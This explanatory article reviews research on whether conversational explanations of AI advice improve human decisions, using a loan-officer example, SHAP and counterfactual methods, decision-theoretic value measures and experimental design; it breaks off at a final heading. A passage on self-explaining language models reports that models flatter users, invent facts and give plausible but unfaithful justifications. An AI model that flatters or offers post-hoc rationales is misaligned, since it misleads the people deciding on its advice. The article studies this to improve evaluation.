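# How to evaluate whether conversational explanations help people make better decisions with AI

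## What a conversational explanation is and what it could improve

A conversational explanation explains an AI system's advice over several turns, as the user asks questions and the system answers them. It belongs to explainable AI (XAI), research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of that research has produced static explanations, such as a bar chart of the factors behind a prediction, which the user sees once and cannot ask questions about. An explanation dashboard falls between the two, because the user can open different explanations from a menu but cannot have a dialogue with the system.

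People usually hope that a conversational explanation will help users make better decisions. This needs to be tested, and it is easy to misjudge, because users can enjoy a conversation and learn something about the model from it without making better decisions.

### A loan officer and an AI that is right 70% of the time

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), online participants judged whether loan applicants were credit-worthy. For each applicant, they read eleven facts, including income, the amount requested and credit history. An AI system also offered its own judgement, which was right for seven applicants in ten.

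They used a two-stage decision. The person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and any explanation that comes with it, and may change her answer. The first answer matters because an officer whose final answer matches the AI's may have followed its advice or may have already chosen that answer.

### The explanations a dialogue draws on

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a standard version called SHAP. It starts from the average prediction and accounts for the distance to this applicant's prediction, so that the contributions add up:

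f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the prediction for the applicant, φ₀ is the average prediction, and each other φ is the contribution of one feature.

In an invented example, a model uses only income and credit history to give a score out of 100, with 50 needed for approval. The average score is 60. The expected score is 40 given only this applicant's short credit history, 72 given only her income, and 44 given both. If credit history is revealed first, it lowers the score by 20 points, and income then raises it by 4. If income is revealed first, it raises the score by 12, and credit history then lowers it by 28. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, which gives −24 for credit history and +8 for income, and 60 − 24 + 8 = 44. Eleven features have 2,048 combinations of known and unknown, so programs often estimate the averages from samples.

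Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods of this additive form, only this division meets three conditions: the contributions sum to the prediction, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature whose effect grows never gets less credit. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, the proof assumes a rule for what the model's output would be when a feature is unknown, and somebody has to choose that rule. Few users would guess that this choice exists. One program may average over the incomes of all applicants, and another only over applicants with equally short credit histories, so the two can report different contributions for the same person.

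A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the file that would have produced a different outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. Everything else in the file stays the same, and ideally the change is the smallest that would alter the outcome. Finding the smallest change requires a measure of distance, and it is hard to see a neutral way to weigh £5,000 of income against two years of credit history. Wachter and colleagues think that several counterfactuals will often be more informative to the applicant than a single one. Such explanations describe only the model's behavior, so the one in this example would still be true even if income had no causal effect on repayment.

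In a what-if query, the user chooses a change to the input and the program reruns the model. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an interface where the user edits one case and sees the new prediction.

Global feature plots describe the model across all applicants. The usual one is the partial dependence plot, and *How Much Can We See?* (2019) explains how to draw it. To plot income, a program sets every applicant's income to £20,000, leaves their other details unchanged and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this at £21,000 and so on. If a higher income raises the score of half the applicants and lowers that of the other half, the effects may cancel out and leave the curve flat. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) therefore draws a separate curve for each individual, in what is called an individual conditional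 expectation (ICE) plot.

A dialogue might combine these pieces as follows. The officer has read the file from the SHAP example, with one year of credit history and an income of £34,000, and decided to approve. The AI advises rejection, with a score of 44. She asks why, and the assistant uses SHAP to answer that the short credit history took off 24 points while income added 8. She asks for the smallest change that would have led to approval. A counterfactual search returns an income of £41,000, which may puzzle her, since income already counts in the applicant's favour. She asks what would happen with three years of credit history, and the assistant reruns the model and gets a score of 57. She then asks whether a longer history always helps. The partial dependence plot shows that the average score rises until about five years and then levels off.

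All of this accurately describes the model, but she can't tell from it whether this applicant is among the seven in ten that the AI gets right. The conversation can improve her decision only if she uses it, for instance by noticing that the applicant arrived from abroad last year and that one year of credit history therefore means less than usual.

### Three ways to build the dialogue

With a scripted assistant, the user clicks a prepared question in a menu, may also pick a feature from a list, and gets the matching chart with a line of text. The basic assistant that He and colleagues built works this way. An assistant that accepts typed questions can still be scripted. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses a language model to translate what people type into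 commands from a fixed grammar.

A tool-calling assistant uses a language model to manage the conversation and separate programs to generate the explanations. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides eleven functions. One returns the prediction, and the other ten cover questions such as why the predictive model gave this outcome, why it did not give another, and what data its developers trained it on. The language model chooses a function and fills in the details from the conversation, including which applicant "her" refers to. If a detail is missing, it prompts the user for it. Then it runs the function and puts the result into words.

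In such a system, the reply may misreport what the function returned, or the function itself may explain the loan model poorly. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish these errors and test only for the first, so a chat system could pass their test while accurately relaying a misleading chart.

Both designs explain a separate loan model. A self-explaining language model gives the advice itself, and the user then asks the same model for its reasons. Here no SHAP value or rerun stands behind the reply, which is simply more text from the source of the advice. That raises a question of faithfulness, meaning the degree to which an explanation correctly describes how the model reached its output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, and they give three grounds for doubt:

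- The model writes its explanation by the same process that produced the answer, without access to any information about that process.
- A request for reasons can alter the answer that the reasons are supposed to explain.
- Language models tend to flatter users and to make things up, so a wrong answer can arrive with a coherent justification.

Users are poorly placed to notice when an explanation doesn't reflect how the AI reached its recommendation. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, describe a man who asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant cites his child and his liking for the outdoors, both of which he had mentioned. He has no way to tell whether those facts produced the recommendation or the assistant put them together afterwards.

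Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without examining the model's internals. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word into a question and see whether the answer changes. In their example, a man stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that he did it to be helpful. When the question says he did it "secretly", the model answers that he wanted the credit. A faithful explanation should mention the inserted word if it changed the answer and leave it out otherwise. Across many such pairs, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation was near zero in two models of 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After training that rewarded this match, the correlation reached 0.66. A different kind of training taught the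 models to predict which insertions changed their answers, but their explanations still failed to mention those insertions, so the ability to predict them may not be enough to make explanations faithful.

Size seems to help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own answer would flip, and each doubling in model size went with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher. (A successful edit shows that the model can find a way across its own boundary. It does not quite show what the original answer rested on.)

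Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat a model's self-explanation as an argument to weigh instead of a report on its reasoning. This is reasonable up to a point, since a good argument for rejecting an application is useful to a loan officer wherever it came from. But the argument won't help her find out that the model based its advice on something irrelevant in the file.

### Why people expected conversation to help

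People want different things from an explanation, and no single method provides them all. Each kind of explanation in the loan example leaves an obvious follow-up question unanswered.

| Explanation | A question it answers | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which facts moved this score, and which way? | Would a higher income raise the score further? |
| Counterfactual | What change would turn rejection into approval? | Which fact mattered most to this score? |
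| What-if query | What would the score be with three years of credit history? | How much did credit history contribute to the actual score? |
| Partial dependence plot | How does the average score move with income? | How would this applicant's score move? |

A dashboard could hold all four, but its user would have to know which one to open. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who regularly used explanation tools. All 26 had worked with SHAP, but none understood its inner workings. Twenty-four disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, 23 wanted to ask their own questions, and 17 wanted the system to decide which method to run. These experienced users strongly preferred dialogue, but their preference is not evidence that dialogue would change decisions such as a diagnosis or a loan.

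A conversational explanation could also repair misunderstandings. A human explainer can notice that a listener has misunderstood and try another way, which Mathur and Desai contrast with an AI tutor that gives a struggling student the same explanation three times. Evidence on how well conversational systems do this is less encouraging than the idea. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine lay people about an AI's scores for credit-limit applications. The participants read the chart correctly but then drew conclusions it did not support. One saw that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that their values must be too low, which feature attribution cannot establish.

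Putting all the charts side by side did not reliably correct such misreadings. People held on to a favourite chart and took the others as confirmation. A tool-calling chat did little better, because it supplied the right chart without explaining why they could not use the earlier one to answer their question. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that giving people the right information does not by itself correct a misreading.

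### Four things that "utility" can mean

Claims that an explanation is useful run together at least four outcomes.

Perceived helpfulness is how helpful users say an explanation is, or which explanation they choose when offered several. Understanding is what they can correctly work out about the model and its explanations. Reliance is how far they follow the model's advice. Decision value is how much the explanation changes the quality of their decisions, compared with the same advice without it.

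Understanding and perceived helpfulness can move in opposite directions. Xuan and colleagues then ran an online study with 316 participants. Some saw only a feature-attribution chart, while others could also ask questions in a chat that pointed out when the chart could not support an inference. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chat. Accuracy was 49.3% for those who had seen only the chart and 61.5% for those who had also used the chat. Yet the chat users gave the chart lower ratings for sufficient detail, one ingredient of perceived helpfulness, presumably because they now knew what was missing.

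Accuracy also rose on the four answerable questions, from 67.6% to 79.2%, which suggests that the chat about limits did more than teach people to pick "cannot tell from this explanation", the right answer to the other six. A fuller version of the chat, which also supplied an explanation that could answer the question, brought overall accuracy to 76.0% and the rating back up. Nobody in the study had to decide on an application, so whether the chat helps people make better decisions is unknown.

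An explanation can also increase reliance on the AI while making decisions worse. Suppose the loan officer gets 75% of her decisions right when she sees the AI's advice without an explanation, because she catches some of its mistakes. If a fluent, persuasive chat then convinces her to accept the advice every time, her accuracy falls to the AI's own 70%.

Some explanations have other purposes. Wachter and colleagues had in mind the applicant, who may want grounds to contest a refusal or to learn what to change before applying again. For her, understanding may matter most. When an explanation is meant to improve the officer's decision, it should be judged by its decision value. The other three outcomes can help explain that result, but a good score on any of them doesn't show that the decision improved.

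## Estimating how much an explanation could help before running a study

Some decision tasks leave so little room for improvement that no explanation could show a benefit, and it is cheaper to find this out before recruiting participants. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to estimate that room from data. The method uses decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to compare real people with an ideal reasoner who makes the best possible use of the available information.

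### The decision problem and the ideal reasoner

For the loan officer, the framework needs five ingredients:

- The state is what nobody knows yet, here whether the applicant will repay.
- The actions are the options, approve or reject.
- The utility function scores every pairing of action and state. The simplest one gives 1 for approving someone who repays or rejecting someone who would default, and 0 otherwise, so that average utility equals accuracy.
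- The signals are whatever the officer can see before she decides: the features in the file (X), the AI's prediction (Ŷ) and the explanation (Z).
- The information model is a joint probability distribution, which describes how often each combination of signals and state occurs.

Accuracy is often the wrong utility function. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the loan officer should approve only when the chance of repayment exceeds 80%. Information that raises her estimate of that chance from 55% to 70% has no value for the decision, because she rejects the applicant either way. When people disagree about the costs, Guo and colleagues calculate the value of the information at every such threshold and keep the lowest.

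The ideal reasoner knows the whole information model. After seeing a signal v, this reasoner updates the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The average score is the rational benchmark:

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

The inner part is the expected utility of action a for someone who has seen v. The reasoner takes the best action for each possible v, and the outer average weights these by how often each v occurs. A reasoner who sees nothing has to treat every applicant alike, which gives the prior-only baseline:

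R(∅) = max_a E( u(a, s) )

In an invented set of 100 applicants, 60 would repay. Approving everyone gives 60 correct decisions, so R(∅) is 0.60. The features sort the applicants into 60 strong ones, of whom 50 would repay, and 40 weak ones, of whom 10 would repay. The best policy approves the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones. It gives 50 + 30 = 80 correct decisions, so R(X) is 0.80. The other 20 decisions are wrong because the features don't contain the information needed to get them right.

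### Three values, and why they can differ

Guo and colleagues define H as the decisions people make without the explanation and B as the average utility that real people achieve.

- Theoretical value = R(X) − R(∅)
- Human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H)
- Behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

The first formula gives the theoretical value, which is the most that anyone could gain from reading the file perfectly instead of not reading it at all. The formula does not include the explanation, so the value depends on the task and is the same for a SHAP chart, a dashboard or a chat. If it is small, the researcher should look for another task.

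The human-complementary value subtracts what people already get out of the file. To calculate R(H), the ideal reasoner sees only the officers' decisions and makes the best use of those. Say the officers approve 60 of the 100 applicants, of whom 48 would repay, and reject 40, of whom 12 would repay. Following their decisions is right 48 + 28 = 76 times, and no other use of them does better, so R(H) is 0.76. The theoretical value of 0.20 looked promising, but the human-complementary value is only 0.04. The officers have already captured four fifths of what the file has to offer, and the most brilliant explanation of it could add four correct decisions in a hundred. (A gain that small also takes a large sample to detect.)

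When decisions are yes-or-no and scored by accuracy, R(H) usually equals the officers' own accuracy, as it does here. It can be higher when people give graded answers. An officer who puts every applicant's chance of repayment 20 points too low may rank applicants well but still reject too many, and the ideal reasoner would correct for that before scoring her.

In the formal definition, the decisions in H come from people who see the features and the AI's prediction but not the explanation. If a researcher instead collects decisions from officers who saw no AI advice, the gap will also include whatever they would have gained from the advice alone.

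The behavioural value is the decision value measured in a study with participants. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretical value if people start out worse than the prior-only baseline. For example, if officers get 55 of 100 decisions right without an explanation and 78 with one, the behavioural value is 0.23, even though the task's theoretical value is 0.20. Guo and colleagues regard this as a sign of poor task design, since telling participants that 60% of applicants repay could have produced part of the gain.

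### Why the ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

An explanation such as a SHAP chart is the output of a program that takes in the file and the prediction. Suppose somebody has a decision rule that uses the file, the prediction and the chart. The ideal reasoner has the first two and can run the program, so this reasoner can produce the chart and follow the same rule without anyone supplying it. The chart therefore cannot raise the best achievable score. It cannot lower it either, because the reasoner is free to ignore it. Hence

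R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The prediction is also calculated from the file, so by the same argument it adds nothing for a reasoner who has all the model's inputs.

The formal proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. It concerns a "garbling", which is any signal that can be produced by processing another signal, with or without added noise. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when every ideal decision-maker, whatever the stakes and prior beliefs, would do at least as well with the original. An explanation is a garbling of the file and the prediction, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had noted in passing.

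So anyone who expects this kind of explanation to help is assuming that people use the features imperfectly, which is a safe assumption. Guo and colleagues describe how it might help. Some people miss details in the file, like an officer who skims past the one-year credit history, and they may find the chart easier to use than the raw facts. Others hold reasonable beliefs but act on them inconsistently, and an explanation may help them judge whether the AI's prediction is right. A SHAP chart doesn't help people who have no idea how the features relate to repayment, or how reliable the model is, because they have no grounds for judging the chart. They would need something more direct, such as the probability that this prediction is correct.

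### Estimating the values from real data

The 100 invented applicants fell into two groups. Real files vary more, and in text or image data almost every case is unique. The calculation is then no longer useful, because a reasoner who has seen each case once with its true label can look up the answer and score 100%.

Guo and colleagues deal with this by coarsening, or grouping similar cases and treating each group as a single signal. Their algorithm splits the data in half, uses one half to estimate how often each state occurs in each group, and scores the resulting decisions on both halves. It repeats this for different numbers of groups, discards any grouping that scores more than about one percentage point higher on the half used for estimation than on the other half, and keeps the best of the rest. It forms these groups within larger groups of cases that share a prediction and have similar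 explanations. Otherwise, a crude grouping of the text could make the explanation look more informative than the text it came from.

A participant who reads the full review may notice something that coarsening removed, and then the benchmark is no longer an upper limit on how well people can do. Guo and colleagues recommend showing participants the coarsened material too, but a loan officer probably wouldn't want to read a coarsened file. They also concede that the benchmark still isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit if the model and the explanation used the original material. It seems best to treat a benchmark for text or images as an approximate limit that participants could exceed.

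Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use a different estimator. They train one statistical model to predict the state from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions plus the new signal. They then choose the best action under each model and compare the scores. This avoids the grouping, but both models must give reliable probabilities on cases outside their training data.

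The ceiling is harder to estimate when the officer knows something that the file doesn't mention, such as that an applicant arrived from abroad last year. R(X) is then too low as a ceiling on what she could achieve. The suggested check is to give the ideal reasoner the officers' decisions as well as the features. If R(X, H) is higher than R(X), the officers must know something that the file lacks, and R(X, H) becomes the ceiling. In the loan example, an R(X, H) of 0.83 would raise the human-complementary value from 0.04 to 0.07.

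A recorded decision captures only part of what a person knows. An officer may have weighed three private facts, but the data will contain only "approve". More detailed records reveal more of that knowledge. When Guo, Wu and colleagues used radiologists' written reports instead of their decisions alone, they found that the reports contained information about heart problems that five image models had missed, and that the models also captured information missing from the reports.

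### Two old experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues tried the framework on two published studies, besides a simulated audit of a language model.

The first is Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, which people can barely do: they were right 51.1% of the time alone, where guessing gives 50%. The model was right for 87%. Participants who saw its verdict reached 61.9%, so there was plenty left to gain. In the reanalysis, all three kinds of explanation improved on the verdict alone:

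| Added to the AI's verdict | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of influential words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The last row is troubling because random highlighting cannot show anyone which words matter, yet it came with most of the benefit. Lai and Tan also reported that people followed the model 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. By a rough calculation, someone who blindly accepted 78.7% of the model's verdicts and gave the opposite answer to the rest would be right about 71% of the time, because the model is usually right. Participants with the real heatmap were right 72.5% of the time, so indiscriminate acceptance would have produced nearly the same score.

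The human-complementary value was large here partly because people were underusing the AI's verdict, and there are simpler remedies for that than an explanation. One line telling participants that the AI was about 87% accurate brought their own accuracy to 74.6%, higher than any of the explanations did. The estimate measures how much people are missing, but researchers still have to work out how to provide it.

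The second study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. In pilots, participants got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right, compared with 84% for the AI. Everyone in the comparison saw the AI's advice and its confidence, and some also saw highlighted text. Across four kinds of explanation and both sets of reviews, the estimated gain in the reanalysis ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. The lowest estimate was for beer reviews with highlights for both possible answers, and its interval of −0.03 to −0.01 indicates slight harm.

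Guo and colleagues argue that their framework would have predicted this. For seven of the eight combinations, the explanation gave the ideal reasoner almost no information beyond what people's decisions already revealed. The argument is reasonable, but they made the prediction after seeing the results. It also relies on the information an explanation conveys directly, R(H, Z) − R(H), while in their theory an explanation can also help indirectly, by getting people to use the text better. A low value therefore suggests that an explanation may fail but doesn't prove that it will.

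Guo, Wu and colleagues ran a study that was closer to a forward test. Their 421 participants estimated house prices from six features, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. Two of the features had meaningless names, "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people understood. Both had an average error of about 14%, but the first AI's predictions contained more information that people lacked. Some participants saw an ordinary SHAP table, and others saw the same table with highlights on the features where the AI's predictions contained information missing from earlier participants' estimates.

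With the six-feature AI, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation, 5.88 with the SHAP table and 6.94 with the highlights. With the four-feature AI, it fell by only 5.31 points with the highlights. With the six-feature AI, then, the ordinary explanation had no measurable benefit, while pointing people to what they were missing reduced error by about one more point. This is a proof of concept, because the experimenters disguised two features to create the gap, but it suggests that a human-complementary value can guide the design of an explanation as well as the choice of task.

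### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) starts from the disappointing results of past experiments. It argues that explanations produce complementary performance, where a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone, only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer.

When an AI claims that a maze has a path to the exit, a person must either trust the claim or search the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check it in seconds by tracing it. Many computational problems are similar, in that a solution can take exponentially long to find but is quick to check. A chart of influential features describes how the AI arrived at its answer, but it doesn't let her check the answer in the same way, because an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one.

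Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the 24 where it did not, 21 teams fell short of complementary performance, and the other three reached it with the AI's advice and confidence alone. In the five where it did, all the teams reached complementary performance. This close fit may partly reflect how the studies were sorted, because whether an explanation "enables verification" is a matter of judgement, and Fok and Weld made that judgement when the results were already public.

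Better evidence comes from five experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which used mazes and a simulated AI and varied how much effort it took to check the AI's advice. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance, the habit of following the AI's advice when it is wrong, in easy mazes. They did reduce it in harder mazes, and more so when they were easier to read. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. People seem to check the advice when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves and the answer matters enough to them.

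Guo and colleagues object that verification is too narrow a requirement. An explanation can be useful without revealing whether a particular answer is right, because it may change how people use the other information they have. Their example is a summary of the model's accuracy that is identical for every case. The summary doesn't help the officer verify any particular answer, but if it shows that the model is unreliable, she may rely more on what she knows about the applicant.

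The disagreement is partly about which baseline to use. Lai and Tan's heatmaps raised accuracy by ten points, which Guo and colleagues count as a gain. Fok and Weld count the same study as a failure because the human-AI team still finished well below the AI's 87%. Someone who wants to know whether an explanation improves on advice alone needs to measure the gain, while someone deciding whether to involve a human at all needs to compare the team with the AI.

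The two accounts of how explanations help are more compatible than the objection suggests. The path through a maze contains no information that isn't already in the maze, so an ideal reasoner would have no use for it. It helps a person because searching takes effort, and Fok and Weld identify that saving more clearly than can a formula that assumes reasoning is effortless. The framework also accounts for cases where verification is easy but helps little, such as easy mazes, which people can solve without help. It is plausible that explanations also help in other ways, but neither reanalysis demonstrates this. The gains in deception detection seem to come mostly from people accepting more answers from an AI that was usually right.

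Loan decisions are poorly suited to strict verification because repayment lies in the future. Fok and Weld list loan applications among the tasks that may have no demonstrably correct answer. The officer can check only whether the AI read the file correctly and whether its reason applies to this applicant.

### What changes in a conversation

In the formulas, an explanation is a fixed calculation from the file and the prediction. A conversation can differ because the user chooses the questions and the assistant may bring in facts from elsewhere. The following extension of the framework is the author's own, not a published result.

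An ideal reasoner gains nothing from choosing the questions. Suppose a loan officer uses an assistant that can only run functions on the loan model. Each question depends on what she knows and on the earlier replies, and each reply is calculated from the file. An ideal reasoner with her knowledge could work out every reply in advance, so a twenty-turn conversation would add no more than a single chart. Any advantage of conversation would come from saving a real person effort, since she can ask about the one thing that puzzles her and skip the rest. However, this also lets her ask only the questions whose answers she expects to like.

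Conversation makes the values harder to estimate. A static chart exists before the study begins, so a researcher can calculate what it conveys. Conversations take place during the study, and two officers with the same file will have different ones. For a menu-based assistant, the researcher could give the ideal reasoner every reply on the menu, which puts an upper limit on what the replies convey directly. For an assistant that takes free-form questions, the researcher needs pilot conversations to estimate the values.

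The transcripts from those pilots can include facts that came from the officer. For example, an officer might type "does the model know she moved here last year?" An analyst who finds that transcripts predict repayment better than files do might then wrongly credit the assistant. To avoid this, the comparison has to include what the officer already knew, or at least her first decision.

Outside knowledge is different because it can raise the ceiling, the most that anyone can achieve. If the assistant adds facts K, the ceiling becomes R(X, H, K) and the human-complementary value becomes R(X, H, K) − R(H). For example, if the officers know nothing beyond the file, the old ceiling is 0.80. The assistant might then report that the applicant's employer announced closures last week. If facts like this raise the ceiling to 0.86, the human-complementary value rises from 0.04 to 0.10.

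Only facts about the particular case can raise the ceiling, meaning the best decisions an ideal reasoner could make with the available information. If the assistant explains that credit records rarely follow people across borders, it may help the loan officer a great deal, but the ideal reasoner already knows how often applicants with such files repay. General knowledge of this kind helps people get closer to the ceiling without raising it. When a case-specific fact does improve decisions, the benefit comes from the information, so a note in the file might have helped as much as the conversation.

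Some evidence suggests that adding content matters more than improving the wording. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well a language model's justification lets a reader judge whether its answer is correct. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a reader who accepts everything gets only 0.5. On school arithmetic, rewriting the justifications in numbered steps, formal prose or simpler language lowered the score for all three models tested. On factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text. This raised the score in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.09, which is unsurprising because the marks pointed to the errors.

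The readers in those comparisons were language models. In a smaller check on competition mathematics, 19 students judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one.

An assistant can also get its outside facts wrong. The ideal reasoner knows how often the assistant is wrong and discounts its reports accordingly, so in theory extra facts never do harm. But a real officer who believes a false report of a factory closure may turn down an applicant she would have been right to approve.

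## Designing a comparison that isolates the conversation

Suppose loan officers who chat with an AI assistant make better decisions than officers who work alone. The chat group also received the AI's advice, several explanations and more time with each file, and any of these could have caused the improvement. To isolate the effect of the conversation, a study needs another group that gets the same advice, explanations and time but can't chat with the assistant.

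### Choosing the groups

Most studies choose from six kinds of group. Each row of the table adds something to the row above it.

| Group | What a comparison with the row above isolates |
|---|---|
| Person alone | (starting point) |
| Advice alone | The AI's answer |
| Static explanation | One fixed explanation |
| Dashboard or written answers with the chat's content | More content, and the freedom to choose what to read |
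| Scripted chat | The dialogue format, with fixed wording |
| Language-model chat | Free-form questions, and replies written for this user |

Few budgets will cover all six conditions. For a claim about conversation, the three to keep are probably advice alone, written answers and language-model chat. The difference between chat and advice alone is the chat's decision value, and the difference between chat and written answers is the part of that value that comes from conversing. A claim of complementary performance also requires a condition in which people work alone.

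*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows why the advice-alone group matters. In one experiment, people working alone solved 24.6% of a set of visual puzzles. Four other groups saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities. They solved 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Without the advice-alone group, the explanations would have seemed to double people's accuracy. The design is flawed, though, because the answers in the written-explanation group came from a different model than those in the heatmap and probability groups. Both models were right on six puzzles in ten, but one model's mistakes may be easier to spot than the other's.

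A health trial shows the same problem for chat. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) randomly assigned 915 US adults to no message, an expert-written text, a single AI-written message or a chatbot. Intentions to take a stool test rose by 7.5 points out of 100 with the expert text and by about 13 or 14 points with either AI version. People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single AI message, but the trial found no significant difference in intentions between the two. If the researchers had compared the chatbot only with no message, the increase would have seemed to come from the conversation.

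Comparing chat with no chat is more informative when the groups' results are similar. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or decided without advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ across the three groups.

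### Giving both groups the same content

Written answers are a fair comparison only if they cover what the chat covers, and this is easy to get wrong. *ReLay* (2026) compared static with interactive summaries of research. All 50 participants used the static version first, so practice could have raised their scores with the interactive one. People wrote the static summaries, which averaged 398 words, while AI wrote the interactive ones, which averaged 285. Lomo and Singh (2025), in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, plan to compare static charts with spoken-style dialogue in a deception-detection task. If the dialogue does better, it could be because people prefer words to charts.

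One solution is to keep the chat screen and remove the ability to reply. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots affect people's values, gave its control group a fixed AI-written passage under the same "AI assistant" heading, without a text box. Another solution is to have each person in the control group read a finished conversation from someone in the chat group, so that both see the same words but only the person who chatted chose the questions.

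*When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* (VanLehn et al., 2007) reports seven experiments in which physics students covered the same content through dialogue or by reading. According to LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, the formats did equally well in all but one experiment. In that one, students who had never taken college physics worked from materials meant for students who had, and a human tutor did better than a simple computer tutor. Conversation may therefore matter most when people can't follow the written version. Comparing a chat with badly written answers will show a benefit that better writing might also have produced, so it is worth testing the written answers on a few readers first.

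### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

In a one-stage study, participants see the file, the advice and the explanation together and answer once. In a two-stage study, they also answer before seeing the advice, which shows whether the advice changed their minds.

However, asking for a first answer changes what people do. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, and others first recorded a provisional diagnosis. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. They also rated the AI as less useful, and took about as long as the other group. Every group in a study should therefore use the same format, and the results may not carry over to a workplace that uses the other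 one. If hardly anybody changes a first answer in any group, the format may be hiding an effect, and adding a small group that sees the AI's answer immediately would help to check.

A third stage can separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, while confidence rose only at that last stage. If the experiment had compared only the first and last answers, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the explanation. Extra stages also give people more chances to think, so some participants should answer the third time without an explanation.

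### How often the AI is wrong, and what people know about it

The AI in a study has to be wrong often enough to show whether a chat helps people catch its mistakes. If 60 people in a group each make ten decisions and the AI is right 95% of the time, the group sees wrong advice only 30 times, which is too few. At 70% accuracy, the group sees wrong advice 180 times. Researchers often select cases to raise the error rate, and they then need to tell participants the AI's accuracy on those cases. If participants are told that the AI is 90% accurate but get cases where it is right 60% of the time, anyone who sensibly believes the stated figure will look over-reliant. When participants get feedback, a sign of this mistake is that they accept the AI's advice often at first and less often as they discover its true accuracy.

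*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information for a perfect reasoner to find the best choice. Meeting it usually means telling participants how common each outcome is, how reliable the AI is and how the study will score them. Of 39 studies that reported flawed decisions, only ten met this standard in at least one condition.

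Hullman and colleagues invent an example in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late. Those who see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that nobody could have worked out the best choice from what the participants knew. The difference between the randomly assigned groups would still be real, but the researchers couldn't tell how far either group fell short of good judgement.

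### Leaving people room to beat the AI

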